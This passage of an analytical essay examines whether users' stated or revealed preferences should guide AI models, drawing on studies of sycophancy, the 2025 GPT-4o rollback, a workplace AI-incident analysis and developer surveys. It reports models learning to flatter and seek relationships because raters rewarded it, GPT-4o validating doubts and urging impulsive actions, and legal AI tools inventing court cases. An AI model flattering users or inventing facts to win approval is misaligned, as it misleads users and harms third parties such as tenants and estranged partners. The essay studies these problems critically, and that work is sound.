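If statements predict choices poorly, a team might ignore them and train its assistant on choices instead. *PRISM-X* reports results for two Llama models that Kirk and colleagues trained this way, using *PRISM* ratings. Participants rated one model 4.3 points out of 100 above the standard Llama model, and the other, which was adjusted for each individual, 5.8 points above it. The difference of only 1.5 points is consistent with the small gains from personalization that Chen and colleagues found.

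To find out what had changed, the researchers had another language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. These included *sycophancy* (excessive agreement, flattery and reluctance to disagree) and relationship-seeking (the model presents itself as a friend and tries to build an emotional connection). The third column below gives the extra rating points that participants awarded for each one-point increase in a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

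| Trait | Increase after training on ratings | Extra rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column roughly estimates how much each change added to the ratings. Specific content added the most, and few participants would disown their preference for it on reflection, so the training did not work only by teaching the model to flatter. But it did teach flattery, which people rewarded. The trained models also wrote longer answers. All of these figures depend on an AI grader. Its scores were very consistent when the researchers ran it again, but that doesn't show that it recognises flattery as a person would.

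Some measures of people's choices also conflict with each other. The model that participants rated highest was usually the one they said they would pay most for (72% of the time), but it was the one they spoke to first or wrote most to only about 30% to 39% of the time. Two teams could therefore both claim to follow revealed preferences and still build different assistants, if one trained on ratings and the other on how long people keep talking.

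A much larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

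OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

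This was a failure to interpret choices, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment. The episode also doesn't show that expert testers are generally the better guide. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and nobody publishes an explanation of those. OpenAI gave a more useful diagnosis in its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

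OpenAI says it will now treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even if users in a trial like the model. It also plans to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### How people judge an assistant that flatters them

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the effects of other changes in an update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either supported them or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds. The researchers had modified the system to affirm the user's actions in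 one condition but not in the other.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering AI's responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. After the real conversations, those who had used it considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

People reported these intentions straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how many apologies were never made. In the live conversations, the researchers also couldn't know who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have been blaming themselves unfairly, in which case reassurance was good advice. The imagined disputes avoid this problem and showed larger effects, but the participants had no relationship to lose.

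Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one AI model on more ordinary tasks. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Two others were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

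The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. Each person used only one version. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The objective version made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails or to how often people changed their opinions.

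The two flattering versions, however, received no higher ratings than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, so it may have provided as much agreement as most people wanted. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference.

These results don't establish that participants preferred a less accurate assistant. The accuracy figures come from factual tests, but participants discussed opinions and emails, where they had little chance to notice a difference in accuracy. They may also have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its honesty. Its instructions were to be respectful but also to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and someone can welcome a correction but resent how it is delivered. The politeness item in the workers' survey mixed the same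 two traits. Testing a fifth version, equally accurate but with a courteous opening, would help show which one people minded.

Other researchers have studied what happens after people rate a response. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a harm that emerges over time in people's dealings with other people, so nobody could notice it in a single session. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them, so a person can know that an assistant flatters her and still leave the conversation more certain that she is right.

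### Whether to follow the statement or the choice

There is a good case for trusting what people choose over what they say they want. People can state a preference without having to live with the result, and they know which answers sound respectable. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own study gave the version built for accuracy the lowest marks for respect and satisfaction. A lawyer who ticks "be blunt with me" hasn't yet had an assistant tell her that her argument fails. If a team builds a blunt assistant based on her answer, she might stop using it within a week.

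But a choice reflects only what the person could see when she made it. The lawyer can easily see that a draft is long or opens with a compliment, but she may not notice that it lacks a break clause (which lets a tenant end the lease early), and she relies on the assistant partly to catch such omissions. Her ratings are therefore good evidence about layout, tone and length, provided she has to do the checking that a long draft requires. They are weaker evidence about errors and omissions, because a confident, agreeable draft can earn a high rating by hiding the problem. There, her general statement that she wants to hear about every error may be the better guide, even if her ratings contradict it.

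A team can test this with a small experiment. It takes leases with known faults and prepares two reviews of each, one that praises the draft without mentioning the fault and one that points the fault out. Lawyers rate both reviews. The team then tells them about the fault and what it could cost the client, asks them to rate the reviews again, and asks which set of ratings the assistant should learn from. The second set is closer to an endorsed preference. The team should also include some leases with no fault, for which the critical review is a false alarm. Otherwise the lawyers will learn that the critical review is always right and favour it without thinking.

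If a lawyer's second ratings still favour the friendly tone but her comments ask for the missing clause, the team can give her both. If she still prefers the review that missed the fault, overruling her is harder to justify. Designers who ignore both what people say and what they choose, on the grounds that people would want something else on reflection, are substituting their own judgment for the user's. Someone who talks to an assistant after a quarrel may know that she wants comfort rather than an assessment, and may still want it the next morning.

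But her endorsement doesn't settle everything, because the other person in the quarrel also has a stake in whether she apologises. Nobody in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues asked that person to rate the AI. Similarly, the tenant who signs the lease has a stake in the AI's review but isn't asked to rate it. If the assistant passes over a missing break clause because the landlord's lawyer prefers reviews without criticism, the tenant may discover the omission only when she needs to move out.

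## Whether stated preferences predict what people accept at work

A lawyer can rate an AI assistant's draft highly and still stop using the assistant a month later, so ratings alone don't show whether stated preferences predict what people will accept at work. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues make the most direct claim that preferences do predict this. In their study of workplace AI incidents, they conclude that 83% stem from a mismatch between the traits workers wanted and the traits the system showed, and that developers may be responsible for 74% of those mismatches. If they are right, a survey before launch could warn a firm about most of the failures that later make the news.

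### From 1,256 incidents to 179

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 1,256 incidents in November 2025. Anyone can submit a case, usually with news reports as evidence, and editors review it. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the incidents in three rounds, and checked a sample of 100 in each round. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

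| What GPT-5 decided | What remained | Kappa between two researchers | Kappa between researchers and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a worker or organisation was using AI to help with, automate or manage a task | 286 incidents | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 with a revised prompt |
| Which of the 171 surveyed tasks the AI was doing when it caused the incident | 214 incidents, 482 task occurrences | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 with a revised prompt |
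| Whether the AI showed an unwanted trait that led to the incident | 179 incidents, 378 task occurrences | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A task occurrence is one task in one incident. If a lawyer got into trouble after using AI for both research and drafting, her incident contains two task occurrences.

In the last round, GPT-5 read the news reports and answered two questions about each trait in the twelve pairs. For "imaginative", the first question was whether the system had been imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical, and the second was whether the incident would still have happened if the system had not been imaginative. The researchers counted a mismatch if GPT-5 answered yes to the first and no to the second, and the surveyed workers had also preferred a practical system for that task.

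The two headline percentages have different denominators, so multiplying them does not give a valid estimate of how many incidents developers caused. The 83% is 179 of the 214 workplace incidents that involved a surveyed task. Another 72 involved none (the paper reports 66, but 286 minus 214 is 72), so the 179 are 63% of all 286 workplace incidents. The 74% is a share of task occurrences. The paper reports it as 73.6%, but its own counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5%.

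The kappas are also less reassuring than they look. In the first two rounds, the researchers found GPT-5's errors in a sample of 100 incidents, revised the prompt to prevent them, and then measured agreement on the same 100. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, and it may not carry over to the other incidents. In the last two rounds, they marked whether they agreed with GPT-5's answers, which makes agreement more likely than if they had read the news and answered before seeing them. A stricter check would use 100 new incidents and hide GPT-5's answers until the researchers had given their own.

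Even perfect agreement between readers would not make the second question easier to answer, because a news report rarely contains enough detail to determine what would have happened with a different system, and two readers can agree on a wrong guess. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as an experiment would.

### What the incidents leave out

The researchers only examined incidents, so we don't know how often systems with unwanted traits cause no trouble. The 83% means very different things depending on that number:

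| Trouble-free deployments with at least one unwanted trait (hypothetical) | Odds of a mismatch in incidents, compared with trouble-free deployments |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 20 times as high |
| 50% | About 5 times as high |
| 80% | About 1.3 times as high |
| 84% | About the same |

The true figure could easily be high, because a mismatch on one of the twelve pairs is enough. Suppose GPT-5 and the survey together had a 12% chance of producing a false match on each pair, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.88¹², or 78%, of task occurrences would contain at least one false match, the same share that the study counted as mismatched (378 of 482). This isn't an estimate of the study's error rate, because the actual matches were concentrated on a few pairs, but it shows how a small chance of error on each pair can add up to a large one overall.

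In the most common mismatch, the system was basic but workers wanted a precise one. GPT-5 had to judge whether an incident would still have happened if the AI had not been "fast and simple even if less perfect". The answer is nearly always no when an AI system's mistake caused the incident, because without the mistake there would have been no incident. As noted earlier, few workers would ask for less perfect work, so the survey adds little here.

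The legal incidents have a similar problem. In 93% of those that involved gathering and analysing research data, the system was "imaginative" when lawyers wanted it to be practical, and it had usually made up a court case. But a lawyer who wants an imaginative assistant for a difficult appeal wants new arguments, not invented precedents. If the surveyed lawyers had preferred "imaginative" for legal research, the researchers would not have counted a mismatch on that trait, but the false citations would have done just as much harm.

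These incidents are also odd evidence about what people accept. A South African legal team's AI tool invented cases that ended up in an urgent court filing. According to the study, the lawyers would not have wanted such a system, but they used it anyway. If they had rejected its work, there would have been no incident.

The study is more informative where workers want different things on different tasks. Among the mismatched task occurrences, 10.8% involved a system that was stricter than workers wanted and 8.6% involved one that was more tolerant than they wanted. A designer couldn't have guessed which workers would prefer, so a survey might have helped. In some cases, the workers' preference also seems to bear directly on what went wrong. For example, one system made decisions about field deployments that engineers could not override, even when it raised false alarms, and the surveyed engineers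 had wanted a system they could challenge.

Workers and developers differ on politeness, but it hardly appears in the news reports. Overly polite systems account for 0.4% of the mismatched occurrences, and overly blunt ones account for none. The researchers suggest that such failures may not be newsworthy or may take a long time to surface. Either way, a designer can't learn from these reports whether lawyers who said they wanted a blunt assistant will put up with a polite one.

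The attribution to developers is even weaker. As described earlier, the surveyed developers may not have built any of these systems, and few people rated each task. The study could also hold developers responsible for a task occurrence if their preferences differed from workers' on a single trait.

### Distrust and heavy use

Software developers are a useful group to study because surveys ask them about both their attitudes to AI and their use of it. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest annual survey. It asked how far people trusted AI output in their work:

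| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Developers use the tools despite this limited trust. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day, and about a third of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day with AI.

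The people who answered the trust question were probably almost all users of AI tools. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of developers in the survey use no AI tools. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about use, that leaves about 14,460 users, very close to the number who answered the questions on trust and attitude. If so, around one user in eight works with tools that they don't trust for most of their work, and about one in five (21.5%) uses AI tools despite having an unfavourable view of them. The 62% with a favourable view, which Stack Overflow presents as a share of all respondents, would then leave out the people most likely to have rejected AI.

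The tasks developers use AI for are more consistent with what they say about it. Most use it to generate code in areas they know well (67%) and to debug (61%), where they can check the result, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers depend on. Distrust may therefore predict which tasks people hand over better than it predicts whether they use AI at all. But these are totals for the whole survey, so they don't show that the developers who distrust AI are the ones who keep it away from live systems. Many developers may also have no such systems to look after.

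We can't use Stack Overflow's surveys from these two years to tell whether greater use has made developers more trusting, partly because the wording of the trust question changed. The previous year's survey asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 33% did and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow now reports that 87% have some trust in AI output and calls this a huge increase. But the 87% includes the 48% who trust it when they can easily verify it. A developer who checks everything because she distrusts AI could choose that answer, though the year before she would have been counted as distrusting it. The question about use changed too, as Our World in Data points out, and people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey.

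Distrust also doesn't always lead people to check. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% therefore had doubts and sometimes skipped the check (96 + 52 − 100). The survey also found that 58% used AI on mission-critical services. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers check too little. But the answers are plausible, because checking takes time and 38% said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

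All these figures are self-reports. A firm that wants to know how its lawyers use a drafting assistant can compare their answers with the usage log, which records how long a draft was open before someone filed it and how much of it they changed. If a lawyer says she reads every clause but files ten-page leases after forty seconds, she probably isn't reading every clause. But the log misses any draft she printed and read on the train, and any question she put to a chatbot on her phone. She may also change her behaviour or her answers if she thinks her manager will see the comparison, so it is better for an outside researcher to make it and report only totals.

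### Ranking a source and relying on it

People can misjudge how much they relied on AI even a minute after using it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 US adults consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read a description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited Amazon's AI summaries to make clearly positive and negative versions. They measured a source's influence by how far the ratings moved in its direction.

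On average, participants ranked the reviews as the most helpful source, with a mean rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the AI summary. They ranked the summary above the reviews only 15.6% of the time.

For likelihood of buying, participants correctly identified which source had influenced them more in 67.4% of cases. In 27.8%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. The paper compares the 27.8% with the 15.6% of cases in which people ranked the summary higher, and concludes that the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as people recognised. But the 27.8% leaves out the cases in which people correctly ranked the summary higher. If all these percentages have the same base, those cases add 10.8 points (15.6 − 4.8), and the summary was the stronger influence about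 39% of the time. Always naming the reviews would then have been right in 61% of cases, so participants, at 67%, showed only a little self-knowledge.

However, reviews can be helpful without being influential. If a summary has already persuaded a shopper that a camera is good, four favourable reviews may help her a lot by confirming this, without changing her rating. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and participants only rated products, with no money at stake.

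The order of the sources had a clearer effect. An AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This suggests that asking lawyers whether they rely on a court's judgment or on an AI legal assistant's summary of it won't reveal much about what they do. A team could show the summary first to half of the lawyers and the judgment first to the others, and see whether the two groups give the client different advice.

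### When workers can't say no

Use is a fair test of acceptance only if people are free not to use the tool. If a law firm requires every lease to go through an AI assistant, a lawyer who likes the assistant will use it for every lease. A lawyer who dislikes it may write each lease herself and paste it in afterwards to satisfy the rule. The firm's log would show full use for both, so even a survey that predicted their preferences perfectly would not help predict their logged use.

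People can feel pressure to use AI even when their employer doesn't push them to. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a software engineer who finds his work "definitely less fulfilling" now that he asks AI agents to do the parts he used to enjoy. His manager isn't pushing him to use them, but he fears falling behind the rest of the industry. Someone who saw only his usage log would think he was satisfied with the agents.

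Not using a tool is ambiguous too. The lawyer's client may forbid AI, or she may never have received a login.

Where people have to use a system, their corrections are better evidence of what they accept than their logins. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (IT之家, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers, in which 58% said they spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it. A firm can also look at the choices left to its lawyers, such as which optional features they switch off, which tasks they keep for themselves and whether they keep using the system once the requirement ends.

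Some researchers have avoided the problem by assigning access at random and leaving use voluntary. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. The trials lasted two to eight months. Some developers given access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, never used it. Those who did completed about 26% more tasks a week, according to the combined estimate.

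The estimate has to account for developers who declined to use the tool. Suppose developers with access complete 12% more tasks on average than those without it, and 60% of those with access use the tool. If access doesn't affect the other 40%, the effect on users is 12% ÷ 0.6, or 20%. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because the developers keenest to use the tool may have been faster to begin with.

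Declining a free tool that colleagues are using is about as clear a sign of non-acceptance as a firm can get. But these trials varied whether developers had Copilot, not how it behaved, so they can't show whether the people who declined would have used a stricter or less talkative version. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, described earlier, participants were randomly given assistants with different manners, and the researchers judged the finished emails. The experiment lasted only one session, which is too short for anyone to give up on an assistant.

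### A test that could settle the question

A large law firm could combine the two designs. Before launch, its lawyers say how strict they want the assistant's checks on leases to be, and answer again two weeks later without seeing their first reply. The firm then prepares a strict and a tolerant version of the assistant, both built on the same model. Both flag the same faults, but only the strict version withholds a document until the lawyer has dealt with every one. The firm assigns the versions at random, regardless of what each lawyer asked for, and nobody has to use either. After three months, it counts how many lawyers in each group still use their version. The table gives two invented results.

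| What the lawyer asked for | What she received | Still using it, result A | Still using it, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 80% | 60% |
| Strict | Tolerant | 65% | 75% |
| Tolerant | Strict | 50% | 60% |
| Tolerant | Tolerant | 75% | 75% |

In result A, strict checks raise continued use by 15 percentage points among lawyers who asked for them and lower it by 25 points among those who didn't. Stated preference therefore predicts a 40-point difference in the effect of strict checks. In result B, everyone does better with the tolerant version, and what a lawyer asked for makes no difference. In that case, the firm should ignore the survey and make the tolerant version the default. It could not have learned this by giving each lawyer what she asked for, because nobody who wanted strict checks would have tried the tolerant version.

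With equal numbers in the four rows, the firm would need about 160 lawyers for an 80% chance of detecting a 40-point difference, and about 650 for a 20-point difference. Several firms could run the study together to reach these numbers. Lawyers who share an office will compare versions, and some will borrow a colleague's, so it may be better to assign each version to whole teams, which would require even more lawyers.

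The firm should measure more than continued use, because lawyers might keep using an assistant that lets bad leases through. It should also record what they correct, separating mistakes, such as a missing break clause, from matters of taste, such as "shall" instead of "must". Other lawyers who don't know which version produced a lease can then judge its quality. Some of the documents should contain known faults and others none, as in the earlier test of flattering and critical reviews.

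The firm also has to track lawyers who stop using their version. Someone who abandons the strict version in the first week makes no further corrections to its drafts, so counting corrections only among the remaining users would make that version look better than it is. The main comparison should include everyone who received each version and the leases they went back to writing by hand.

At the end, each lawyer could try the other version for two weeks, see which faults each version had missed, and choose which to keep. Her choice would be much closer to an endorsed preference than her answer before launch, and the firm could check which of her earlier answers had predicted it. The records would also provide the comparison that the incident study lacks, because the firm would know how each version had behaved both on the leases that went wrong and on those that didn't. Faults that someone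 catches before a lease goes out are also far more common than incidents in the news.
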